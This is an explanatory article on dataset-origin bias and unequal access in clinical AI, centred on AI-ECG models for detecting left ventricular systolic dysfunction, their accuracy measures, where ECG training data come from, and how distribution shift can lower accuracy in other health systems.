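# Fairness and unequal access when clinical AI is trained mainly on data from high-income health systems

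## How AI reads a 12-lead ECG and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical AI is software that uses information about a patient, such as a scan or a heart tracing, to estimate the chance of a disease or an outcome. Developers train most of it on records from large, well-equipped hospitals in rich countries, because those hospitals hold millions of digital tests along with the diagnoses that followed. They then offer the tools to hospitals elsewhere, where the patients, common diseases, machines and budgets may be quite different.

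"Elsewhere" mostly means low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which fall below the World Bank's high-income line. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups every 1 July by the previous year's national income per person, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). For the year from July 2026, the upper limit is $1,175 a person for the low-income group and $4,635 for the lower-middle group, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification, 2026*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* lists Brazil and China as upper-middle-income and India and Indonesia as lower-middle-income. Uganda is low-income. The term "LMIC settings" therefore covers both a heart centre in São Paulo and a district clinic in Uganda, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

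The main example here is AI that reads the electrocardiogram, usually shortened to AI-ECG.

### The ECG and the echocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A nurse sticks ten electrodes to the patient's chest and limbs, and the machine combines their signals into twelve traces, called leads, each showing the same ten seconds from a different angle. Doctors use the recording to find abnormal rhythms and heart attacks. Health workers record about a billion ECGs a year, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*.

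The ordinary reading of an ECG is a poor guide to how well the heart pumps, so doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the moving heart. It measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main chamber that each beat pushes out, which is usually a little over half in a healthy heart. A patient whose ejection fraction is below 40% or 35% (definitions vary) has left ventricular systolic dysfunction, or LVSD. Many people with LVSD feel nothing at first. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) puts the symptomless form at 3–6% of the general population. It is treatable once a doctor finds it.

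### From hospital records to a yes or no

Attia and colleagues worked at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, and most later work on LVSD builds on their model. They reasoned that a failing heart muscle changes in structure and chemistry, and that these changes should alter its electrical signal in ways a computer could learn to detect. Older ECG software could not learn such patterns because it measures fixed features, such as the length of an interval, and applies rules that people wrote in advance.

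The Mayo team used existing records, so it did not need to recruit patients. It searched 625,326 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms in the clinic's archive (Mayo Clinic, 2019) and built the model with one pair from each of 44,959 patients. The echocardiogram supplied the correct answer, or label, which was "yes" if the ejection fraction was 35% or less and "no" if it was higher.

The model is a convolutional neural network, a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers inside. Its input is 60,000 measurements, from twelve leads sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds. The first layers slide small filters along each lead, and each filter gives a large value wherever the trace has a certain shape. Later layers combine these values across all twelve leads and reduce them to a single score between 0 and 1. Nobody specifies which shapes matter. The filters start out arbitrary, and so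 do the scores. During training, the computer compares the score for each ECG with its label and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this until sick patients tend to score high and healthy ones low.

Clinics need a positive or negative result, so the developers also choose a cut-off score. The Mayo team chose 0.256 and counted any patient who scored at or above it as positive. Users can change the cut-off without retraining the network.

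Models of this kind depend on routinely collected data, meaning records that staff made during care rather than for research. *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) describes a public dataset of 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University's hospital in New York, with labels taken from the structured fields of echocardiogram reports. The dataset includes only patients who had both tests within a year, so it leaves out people who never saw a doctor or whose doctor never ordered an echocardiogram. Elias and Finer list this as a limitation, along with the dataset's single institution and its 3.4% share of Asian patients.

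### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 imagined patients

Developers test a finished model on patients whose data were not used to train it. The Mayo team used 52,870 such patients, of whom 7.8% had LVSD. The table scales the results down to 1,000 hypothetical patients with the same rate of LVSD.

| | LVSD on echocardiogram | No LVSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ECG positive | 67 | 132 | 199 |
| AI-ECG negative | 11 | 790 | 801 |
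| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of sick people the model flags, here 67 of 78, or 86%. **Specificity** is the share of healthy people it clears, here 790 of 922, also 86%. A patient who has a result needs the predictive values, which measure how often such a result is correct. The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who are sick, here 67 of 199, or 34%, so about two in three alarms are false. The **negative predictive value** is the share of cleared people who are healthy, here 790 of 801, or 99%. Both predictive values change with how common the disease is.

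Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when disease is uncommon. The Mayo model classifies 857 of these 1,000 patients correctly. A program that labelled everyone disease-free would classify 922 correctly but miss every patient who has the disease.

All of these figures depend on the chosen cut-off, but the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a random sick person a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 78 × 922 = 71,916 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and with its AUROC of 0.93, the Mayo model would rank about 66,900 of them correctly. The name comes from a graph that plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under that curve equals the probability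 of ranking a random pair correctly.

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading percentages. **Calibration** is the match between predicted probabilities and what actually happens: of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran a small public model from the Columbia data on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital. For an ejection fraction of 45% or less its AUROC was a respectable 0.835. Yet its average predicted risk was 39.9%, and only 16.0% of the patients had the condition. The move to Boston was not to blame, since the model overstated risk about twofold on its home test patients too. Most of the error went away with one formula:

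logit(*p*′) = logit(*p*) + logit(*π*)

Here *p* is the raw score, *p*′ the corrected one, *π* the share of training ECGs with the condition, and logit(*p*) the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A raw score of 0.5 becomes *π*. The correction lowers every score when *π* is below 0.5, but it keeps the patients in the same order. The AUROC therefore stays the same, so a high AUROC is not evidence of good calibration.

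Each of these measures also uses the echocardiogram as the **reference standard**, the trusted test used to check the model. But the echocardiogram is imperfect. In a Russian study, two standard ways of calculating ejection fraction from the scan agreed poorly with each other.

That study, *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021), is an example of **external validation**, which means testing a finished model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. (The Mayo Clinic used the phrase for its original test on 52,870 patients, but they were its own patients, so that test was internal.) The researchers ran the unchanged Mayo model on 4,277 adults from the general population of Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.82, which is still useful, but at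 the original cut-off of 0.256 sensitivity was only 26.9%, with the model flagging 7 of the 26 people with LVSD. Most of those it missed had scored lower than sick patients at the Mayo Clinic do. With the cut-off lowered to 0.0163, the model caught 22 of the 26, but it also flagged 36% of everyone in the study. Twenty-six cases are very few, and the researchers chose the new cut-off using the same people they then tested it on, so the higher sensitivity probably overstates the model's accuracy. Even so, a reader who saw only the AUROC might have thought the tool ready for use, although it missed most cases at its original cut-off.

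### Where AI-ECG stands in late 2026

Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, judge that detecting LVSD is still the use with the most evidence. They give particular weight to EAGLE, a trial that randomised groups of primary care clinicians to receive the AI's results or not. Clinicians who received the results made more new diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days. It is still unknown whether their patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

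Newer models check for several diseases at once. On 8 June 2026 the US device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared EchoNext, a full-scale model related to the small Columbia model. It checks a 12-lead ECG for structural heart disease, which includes LVSD, faulty valves, thickened heart muscle and high pressure in the lungs' arteries. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, according to NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), the hospital system where it originated and an investor in the company that sells it. The FDA cleared EchoNext as substantially equivalent to an existing product that already checked ECGs for one structural disease, so EchoNext, which the hospital's announcement calls a world first, is new in the range of conditions it covers.

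The company's evidence came from 102,219 patients in four health systems in the United States and Canada. For LVSD, which it defined loosely as an ejection fraction below 45%, sensitivity was 80.1% and specificity 80.4%. About 35% of the people flagged had the condition, close to the figure in the table above. Results for other diseases were weaker, and the model detected only 54.9% of patients with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Every patient in the study had undergone a doctor-ordered echocardiogram, so these figures apply to people already under some suspicion of heart disease. Under the FDA's terms, EchoNext may prompt further tests, but clinicians may not rely on it to make a diagnosis, and its results are not meant to rule out follow-up.

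The other prominent model comes from Imperial College London, whose researchers presented it at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 30 August 2026. They first trained it to match 10.6 million ECGs with their written reports, then trained it on 72,475 ECGs paired with scan results. They tested it on two groups of US patients, one of 5,442 people and one of 61,520. It detected 77% of those with weak pumping in the smaller group (AUROC 0.86) and 81% in the larger (AUROC 0.90).

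The smaller group was probably not an independent test. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) reports that the Columbia dataset has exactly 72,475 training ECGs and 5,442 test ECGs. If the matching numbers are not a coincidence, a model built in London was trained to link ECGs with scans using data from patients at one New York hospital.

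The British Heart Foundation, which paid for the work, published sensitivities without specificities, an omission that matters most for aortic stenosis. In the larger group, the model found 80% of cases, with an AUROC of 0.73. If the ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, the AUROC is at least the average of sensitivity and specificity at any cut-off. Specificity here was therefore at most about 66%, meaning the model wrongly flagged at least a third of the people without the disease.

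The Imperial model has no regulatory approval yet. The team is testing it on ECGs from 590 National Health Service patients in London and Bristol and thinks routine use could be two years away. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* reported that the team's wider research programme also draws on 1.6 million ECGs from Brazil. Some of the data in this field therefore come from outside rich countries.

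### Why poorer health systems could gain most

An echocardiogram takes a costly machine, a trained operator and an appointment, while an ECG takes electrodes and a nurse. Attia and colleagues argued in their Russian paper that where routine echocardiography costs too much, a cheap test for people with symptoms of heart failure could save lives. If a hospital scanned all 1,000 imagined patients, it would find 78 cases of LVSD, at about 13 scans per case. If it scanned only the 199 with a positive AI-ECG, it would find 67 cases, at about three scans per case. That difference could determine whether a hospital with one scanner looks for LVSD at all.

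A hospital that scans only the patients who test positive is in practice using a negative result to rule out disease in the other 801, a use that the FDA's terms for EchoNext exclude. In a rich hospital, a doctor who doubts a negative result can order the scan anyway, but where scanners are scarce, the 11 patients the model missed may never be scanned.

The saving also depends on two separate assumptions. The first is that the model works as well on new patients as it did on earlier ones. If it works less well because its training data came from particular places and institutions, it has dataset-origin bias. The second is that patients can get both the tool and the care that should follow, which a low price does not guarantee. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that clinicians can use EchoNext free through OpenEvidence, an online medical reference service, but a clinic that prints its ECGs on paper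 has no digital recording to send. Shaulian and colleagues also point out that a health system may be able to produce a risk score but lack the scan, specialist or treatment needed to act on it.

Suppose the model is as accurate in a new hospital as it was where it was developed, but only half of the patients it flags get a scan. About 34 of the 78 people with LVSD would then be diagnosed. The number would be the same in a hospital that scanned every flagged patient but where the model had lost half its sensitivity. The first hospital needs scanners and staff, and a better model would do little to help until it had them. The second needs a different cut-off or a model trained on patients like its own.

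## Checking where a model's data came from

A hospital needs to know who a model's training patients were before it can judge whether its own patients resemble them. The most important facts are the country, the type of hospital, the years, the ECG machines, who was tested, and who labelled the recordings. The paper that introduces a model usually gives some of these, and the rest may be in a separate paper about the dataset, if one exists.

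### Tracing a dataset back to its patients

A single dataset name can cover data from many hospitals. For example, the PhysioNet Challenge 2021 collection includes ECGs from China, Germany, Russia and the US state of Georgia, according to *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*. A hospital checking a model trained on this collection has to trace each part separately.

Second-hand descriptions of a dataset can be wrong. A Chinese dataset from hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo contains 45,152 ECGs. *OpenECG* (2025) reports that they came from 45,152 patients, while *Electrocardiographic sex index* reports 10,646 patients, so at least one of the two is wrong. The number of ECGs can also differ between versions of a dataset. The German dataset PTB-XL had 21,837 ECGs when *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* introduced it, but the version used in *BiMa-ECGSR*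 (2026) has 21,799.

How sick the patients in a dataset are depends partly on the type of care it comes from. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) notes that PTB-XL and the collections of two US hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville, come from secondary care, where heart disease is more common. Brazil's CODE collection comes from a telehealth network that local clinics use to send ECGs to distant specialists. In its successor, *CODE-II* (2025), the main reasons for the test were routine examinations and chest pain. Datasets also differ in their share of women, who make up about 61% of the CODE patients and 44% of those at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

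Like the Columbia dataset, even a very large collection of ECGs from routine care leaves out people who never had one. Wake Forest University's medical school in North Carolina holds 3.6 million routine-care ECGs, and 75% of the patients are White, according to *Electrocardiographic sex index*. Austria's LEAD study, with 14,462 people aged 6 to 80, is one of the few datasets that aim to represent a whole population. *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* used it as a test set.

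It matters when data was collected and on which machines, because equipment and medical practice change. The ECG dataset PTB-XL documents its recordings well. It lists the device used for every ECG, along with coded identifiers for the site and the nurse, so a researcher can check whether a model does worse on one machine than on another.

Labels need the most care, because a model learns to reproduce them, mistakes included. *AnyECG* (2026) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has 10.5 million ECGs labelled by a computer program called 12SL. A model trained on those labels learns 12SL's errors too. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* notes that each ECG in the CODE collection was labelled by a single clinician during routine care. *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements*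 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese hospital dataset whose labels all follow one published standard, with 44 main statements and 15 modifiers. Using a standard makes the labels easier to compare with another hospital's, but does not guarantee that the diagnoses are correct.

Combining datasets can also introduce labelling errors. *BiMa-ECGSR* tested a German-trained model on US and Chinese ECGs, which required matching different coding systems. It treated a recording as free of a disorder if the recording had some diagnosis code but not the one for that disorder, with exceptions for a few ambiguous codes. Where doctors note only the main finding, this rule labels some patients as free of disorders they have.

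Developers often leave out demographic details about their training data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI models, though its table adds up to 396. Of these studies, 84% gave no ethnic breakdown of the training data and 31% gave no gender breakdown. Ethnicity was missing from 44% of the US studies and, according to the table, from 93% of the others. Part of that gap may arise because hospitals in some countries do not record ethnicity as American ones do, since almost a third of the studies came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only 16% of the models used open data, so outsiders could not look up the missing details for most of them.

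Some papers omit the source of their data. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* covers 182 studies that used AI to look for signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle. The researchers in 54 of them (30%) did not say where their ECGs came from. None of the 182 studies tested its model on a second dataset.

### Where clinical AI gets its data

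*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) found that the US was the largest source of data for clinical AI as a whole, with 40.8% of databases, compared with 13.7% from China. The study started with 30,576 papers from 2019 in PubMed, an index of medical research. Reviewers screened 2,000 by hand and used their decisions to train a language model, which classified 7,314 papers as original clinical AI research. The reviewers then took two random samples of 300 from these and were able to identify the country behind the data for 505 of the 600 papers.

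The percentages are only approximate. The US share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. The reviewers probably labelled the two samples slightly differently. One sample also lists four databases from North Korea, more than from Brazil, which may be a mistake for South Korea. Each paper counts equally, whether its database covers 200 patients or two million. These problems do not change the broad picture. Of the 505 papers, one used data from Zambia and one from South Africa, and no other African country appears.

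AI tends to be tested on patients in high-income countries, where most of its training data also comes from, but a study's location doesn't show where a particular model's data came from. Yang, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective*, reviewed 159 studies in which AI influenced patients' care. The US had 44 and China 43. High-income countries had 74.0% of the studies, upper-middle-income countries 23.7% and lower-middle-income countries 1.7%. Only one study was in a low-income country, Mozambique.

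Those shares are approximate too. China's 43 studies alone are 27% of the 159, more than the share given for all upper-middle-income countries, so the reviewers must have counted in some other way. But a larger source gives almost the same split. Of 3,106 AI studies on a US government register, 75.3% were in high-income countries, 21.7% in upper-middle-income, 2.8% in lower-middle-income and 0.1% (three studies) in low-income ones, according to *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. A review of 171 studies of AI in real clinical use, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found no patient group from a low-income country.

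In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2026, a team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine compared where 6,362 papers on AI in ophthalmology came from with rates of blindness and numbers of eye doctors. China produced 28.7% of the papers and the US 19.3%. India came third with 431 papers. Most of the research came from countries with more eye doctors, and many countries with a lot of blindness produced little, though China and India were notable exceptions.

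The researchers call this a warning signal but do not claim that AI is already widening inequality. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) explains that the number of papers does not show where clinics use AI, who can get it or whether patients do better. It also does not show where training data came from, since a team in one country can train a model on images from another.

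### ECG collections by country

The table lists major ECG collections that researchers have described in print. Private ones are those that outsiders cannot freely download.

| Collection | Country (income group) | ECGs | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital | US (high) | 10,471,531 | Private | *AnyECG* |
| Chang Gung Memorial Hospital | Taiwan (high) | 4,932,573 | Private | See the 2026 review below |
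| Wake Forest, routine care | US (high) | 3,573,844 | Private | *Electrocardiographic sex index* |
| CODE-II, telehealth in 12 states, 2019–2022 | Brazil (upper-middle) | 2,735,269 | Private | *CODE-II* |
| CODE, telehealth in one state, 2010–2017 | Brazil (upper-middle) | 2,228,236 | Private | *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* |
| Zhongshan Hospital, patients with repeat ECGs | China (upper-middle) | 1,560,551 | Private | *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* |
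| Beth Israel Deaconess, secondary care | US (high) | 1,163,401 | Private | See the 2026 review below |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG, from Beth Israel Deaconess, 2008–2019 | US (high) | 800,035 | Public | *OpenECG* |
| CODE-15%, a part of CODE | Brazil (upper-middle) | 345,779 | Public | *OpenECG* |
| Shaoxing and Ningbo hospitals | China (upper-middle) | 45,152 | Public | *BiMa-ECGSR* |
| Shandong Provincial Hospital, 2019–2020 | China (upper-middle) | 25,770 | Public | Liu and colleagues |
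| PTB-XL, secondary care | Germany (high) | 21,837 | Public | *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* |
| Georgia | US (high) | 10,344 | Public | *BiMa-ECGSR* |

Most ECG recordings used to train medical AI come from high-income countries, but Brazil and China hold about a quarter of those in the table, leaving out MIMIC-IV-ECG and CODE-15% to avoid counting the same recordings twice. Brazil's share is even larger when counting patients instead of recordings. CODE-II covers 2.1 million patients, nearly three times as many as Wake Forest, which has more ECGs because it tested the same people repeatedly.

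No low-income or lower-middle-income country appears in the table. Hospitals in these countries record ECGs, but a recording that stays on paper or in the machine's memory cannot be used to train a model. The main divide in ECG data is therefore between these countries and richer ones, including Brazil and China.

Researchers also use the available data unevenly. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* counted 52 ECG databases across the studies it reviewed, nearly half of them private, and found that seven accounted for 82.6% of use, though its list of the seven includes one database twice. Models that detect heart attacks depend even more heavily on a single source. In *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*, 47 of the reviewed papers (more than 79%) trained models on PTB, an older German dataset of 549 recordings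 from 294 patients.

The nationality of a paper's authors is a poor guide to the nationality of its patients. In the review of 182 studies of poor blood supply, China and India produced the most studies, with 47 and 28, but half of all the studies used the German datasets PTB or PTB-XL, so a model built by an Indian team may have been trained entirely on data from German patients.

*Assessing Africa's position in the development of AI-enabled ECG devices* (Ameziane, Zahidi and colleagues, 2025) counted 6,667 papers from 2019 to 2024 by their authors' country and found no African country in the top ten. China led with 1,572 papers, followed by India with 899 and the US with 643. Canada was tenth with 108. The researchers, who work in Morocco, give no total for Africa, and they searched only for papers in English, so they would have missed work that African teams published in French. They attribute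 Africa's low output to weak research infrastructure, lack of money and too few international partnerships.

In the systematic review *Inteligência Artificial Aplicada à Avaliação de Risco Cardiovascular Baseada em Eletrocardiograma*, Pinheiro, Felberg and colleagues (2026) examined 11 studies of models that predict death or heart disease from an ECG alone. Seven models were trained on data from US patients, two on data from Taiwanese patients, one on data from Canadian patients, and one on data from only 238 patients at a Chinese hospital. Eight of the 11 were externally validated, in the US, the UK, Taiwan or Brazil. Brazil is the only one of these that is not high-income.

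The training data in these eleven studies were more concentrated in rich countries than the collections in the table are. Brazil has millions of ECGs, but developers in this review used data from Brazilian patients only to test models trained on data from Americans. The sample is small, and the reviewers left out models that only diagnose abnormal rhythms.

### Documenting a dataset, and a worked example

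The most detailed guidance on what dataset makers should disclose comes from STANDING Together, an international project described in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The team drafted proposals, had experts and members of the public vote on them repeatedly, and revised the wording between rounds. The final guidance has 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

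The 18 recommendations cover the six facts above and more. A dataset's makers should explain how they chose the records, which groups are missing and why, and how machines or medical practice changed while the data was being collected. For data from routine care, they should also describe how the health system is funded and who can use it, because where patients pay for their own tests, the records leave out people who could not afford them.

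Devices and labels have separate entries because either can introduce bias. Pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in people with darker skin, so a dataset can contain wrong values for one group and correct ones for another. For labels, Alderman and colleagues cite a US algorithm that used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were.

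The 11 recommendations for users include identifying in advance which groups a tool might fail and showing that the data represent the people it is meant for. All 29 recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder could make them compulsory. They rest on expert agreement. The team tried its drafts on datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure, which tested whether the recommendations were usable but not whether better documentation produces fairer models.

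Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist, but a short list is still a practical place to start. The example below shows how a district hospital in Uganda might fill one in for a model that Sau and colleagues published in 2024 to predict death and heart disease. Most of the answers come from the model's entry in Pinheiro and colleagues' review.

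| Question | What the hospital can find | What to ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | 1,163,401 ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston | Did any other hospital contribute? |
| What type of care? | Secondary care, with more heart disease than in the general population | How does it perform on people who come for a routine check? |
| Which years? | Not in the review; the hospital's public dataset covers 2008–2019 | What were the first and last years? |
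| Which ECG machines? | Not in the review | Has anyone tried it on our make of machine? |
| Who were the patients? | The review marks age and sex as not reported | What are the results by age, sex and ethnicity? |
| What were the labels? | Deaths and later illness, with about five years of follow-up | How did the hospital learn of deaths that happened elsewhere? |
| Where else has it been tested? | Three Brazilian groups, one of them people with Chagas disease, and the UK Biobank | Has anyone tested it in Africa? |

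A hospital can find some missing details without the developer's help. Sau and colleagues published another model in 2025, and the review lists the same hospital and the same number of ECGs for both models. For the 2025 model, it also gives the patients' average age (57.7) and the percentage who were men (47.9%). The two models almost certainly share their data, so the Ugandan hospital can compare those figures with its own patients. If most of its patients are in their thirties, it should first ask for results in that age group.

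Under the STANDING Together approach, an entry that remains blank counts as a limitation of the data. For any new test result, the hospital should also compare the source of the test data with the "where" row. MIMIC-IV-ECG is a convenient test set because it is public and large, but it comes from the same Boston hospital that supplied this model's training data. A good score on it would not be external validation, and some patients could be in both datasets.

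## Why accuracy can fall in a different health system

Some models stay accurate in health systems far from where they were trained, so a hospital that has traced a model's training data to Boston still has to work out whether that matters. If accuracy falls, the cause determines whether the hospital can fix the problem itself, for instance with a new cut-off, or needs a different model. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called **distribution shift**.

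### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* stand for a patient's ECG and *y* for the diagnosis, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. P(*x*) describes how often each sort of ECG turns up among a hospital's patients, and P(*y*) is how common the disease is. P(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a patient with a particular ECG has the disease, which is what the model tries to estimate. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* gives two ways to combine them:

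P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*) P(*x*|*y*)

The last term, P(*x*|*y*), is the range of ECGs found among sick people, or among healthy ones.

The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes when a hospital's patients are younger than the training patients, or when its ECG machines take 400 measurements a second instead of 500. If a given ECG still means the same thing, a model that has learned that meaning correctly needs no changes. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) say this holds only if the training data included patients like the new ones, because there is no guarantee of how a model will behave on recordings unlike any in its training. Differences in recording format are easier to deal with, since software can convert the file before the model reads it.

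The disease frequency, P(*y*), changes when a model built in a referral hospital is used in a village screening programme. At the US sites in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026), 8.7% of the patients in both test groups had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Suppose only 2% of the villagers do. If sick villagers' ECGs look like those of sick patients at the US sites, and healthy villagers' ECGs look like those of healthy patients there, then sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but the predictive values change. With the Mayo model's 86% sensitivity and specificity, 34% of the flagged patients had left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) when 7.8% of all patients had it, but at 2% only 11% would. A short formula can correct the model's risk percentages for this change without retraining.

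The link between ECG and disease, P(*y*|*x*), changes when the same tracing means different things in two places. For example, a tall QRS complex (the sharp spike made as the heart's main chambers contract) can indicate thickened heart muscle, but it is also common in healthy young Black men, so it is weaker evidence of disease in a young Nigerian than in a young Scot. A new cut-off may recover some of the missed cases, as it did in the Russian study, but it causes more false alarms and cannot restore the lost information. Castro and colleagues conclude that when a disease appears differently in the body, no correction is possible without strong assumptions about the difference. In practice, the developer has to retrain the model on local patients whose diagnoses are known.

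A change in disease frequency also alters P(*y*|*x*), because when a disease is rarer, a patient with a given ECG is less likely to have it. Here, the link between ECG and disease counts as changed only if P(*y*|*x*) shifts by more than the change in frequency explains.

Different labelling can also change the link between patients' data and their labels, even when the patients are identical. In *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (2023), Jidling, Gedon and colleagues used four Brazilian data collections to build and test a model for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that insects spread in Latin America. In the largest collection, CODE, patients reported whether they had the disease. Two others required two positive blood tests, and the fourth required one. The same person could therefore count as sick in one collection and healthy in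 another. Castro and colleagues see no clean solution except relabelling some of the data.

Hospitals usually differ from the training hospitals in more than one of these ways. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* advises against assuming that P(*y*|*x*) stays fixed when P(*x*) changes, because an unmeasured factor may affect both.

### Heart diseases that are rare in the training hospitals

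LVSD has many causes, which affect the ECG differently. A model might detect 90% of cases caused by blocked coronary arteries but only 60% of cases with other causes. Its sensitivity would be 87% in a hospital where coronary disease causes nine in ten cases, and 69% in one where it causes three in ten. Even if LVSD were equally common in both hospitals, the model would miss more than twice as many cases in the second, because the different mix of causes changes P(*x*|*y*).

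Chagas disease, which a Boston hospital rarely sees, tends to damage the heart's electrical wiring. Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*, found that blocked or delayed conduction was among the best clues to the disease. Other conditions cause these abnormalities too, which may be why models trained elsewhere can still help detect it. The researchers used ECGFounder, a foundation model trained on a US database to recognise 150 ordinary ECG findings. They left it unchanged and trained a small second model to predict Chagas disease from its 150 scores. On two of three Brazilian test groups, the combination beat Jidling and colleagues' model, which had been built on Brazilian data from the start (AUROC 0.72 against 0.62, and 0.73 against 0.59). On the third, the two were about equal and both performed poorly. Brazilian researchers have also tested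 how well a model finds left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) in people already known to have Chagas disease, which is a different task.

Rheumatic heart disease, which follows untreated throat infections and scars the heart valves, is now uncommon in rich countries. In *Foundation Model Artificial Intelligence for Electrocardiogram Detection of Rheumatic Mitral Stenosis*, Sriram, Nenadic and colleagues (2026) adapted a foundation model to detect one form of it, a narrowing of the valve between the heart's left chambers. Each round of training used only 804 ECGs from affected patients, identified by diagnosis codes. The AUROC was 0.89 on internal data and 0.82 on external data. A model can therefore learn to detect a neglected disease from several hundred examples, at least when it is trained specifically for that disease. These results do not show how many patients with rheumatic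 heart disease a general model would miss if its training data included none.

Peripartum cardiomyopathy weakens the heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. It causes LVSD, so an LVSD model should in principle detect it. But the patients are young women, and hospital echocardiogram archives consist mostly of older people. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* (Zheng, Ani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford study that tested a heart failure model on ECGs from 326,518 patient encounters. Accuracy did not differ significantly between racial groups overall, but among patients up to the age of 40 the model did significantly worse in Black patients, and the gap was widest in young Black women. The result covers heart failure of every cause, not just peripartum cardiomyopathy, but a hospital with a busy maternity ward should still ask the developer for figures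 on women of that age.

Other conditions in the same patient can also make a disease harder for a model to detect. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* reports a test of a model for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The test included 440 patients with the disease and 6,600 people of similar age and sex without it. The AUROC was 0.84 overall and above 0.90 in people with low ECG voltage, but 0.75 in people with thickened heart muscle. Years of untreated high blood pressure thicken the heart muscle, so the model would probably do worse in a district where few people with high blood pressure get treatment.

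### Differences between healthy ECGs

Doctors and ECG software compare each recording with normal ranges, most of which come from people of European descent. Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017) published ranges for Brazilian primary care patients in *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, and knew of no earlier ones for any Latin American population. *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs*, a study from Owerri, Nigeria, warns that European ranges do not automatically apply to Africans.

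Differences in ECG timing between racial and ethnic groups are mostly small. In *P wave indices, heart rate variability and anthropometry*, the QRS complex typically lasted 78 milliseconds in healthy South Asian men and 84 in White European men. The South Asian men were also shorter and lighter, which may explain some of the difference. In *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease*, which covers 5,341 men, the QRS complex typically lasted 92 milliseconds in White, Brown and Black men, and their other intervals differed by no more than two milliseconds.

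Researchers disagree about the direction of some differences. Zheng and colleagues write that African Americans may have longer QRS durations than White Americans, while *Towards a phenome-wide catalog of human clinical traits impacted by genetic ancestry* says African Americans tend to have shorter ones. That study analysed the records of 11,166 African Americans and found that QRS duration varied with the share of African ancestry in a person's genes, but the QT interval, which runs from the start of the heart's contraction to the end of its electrical recovery, did not.

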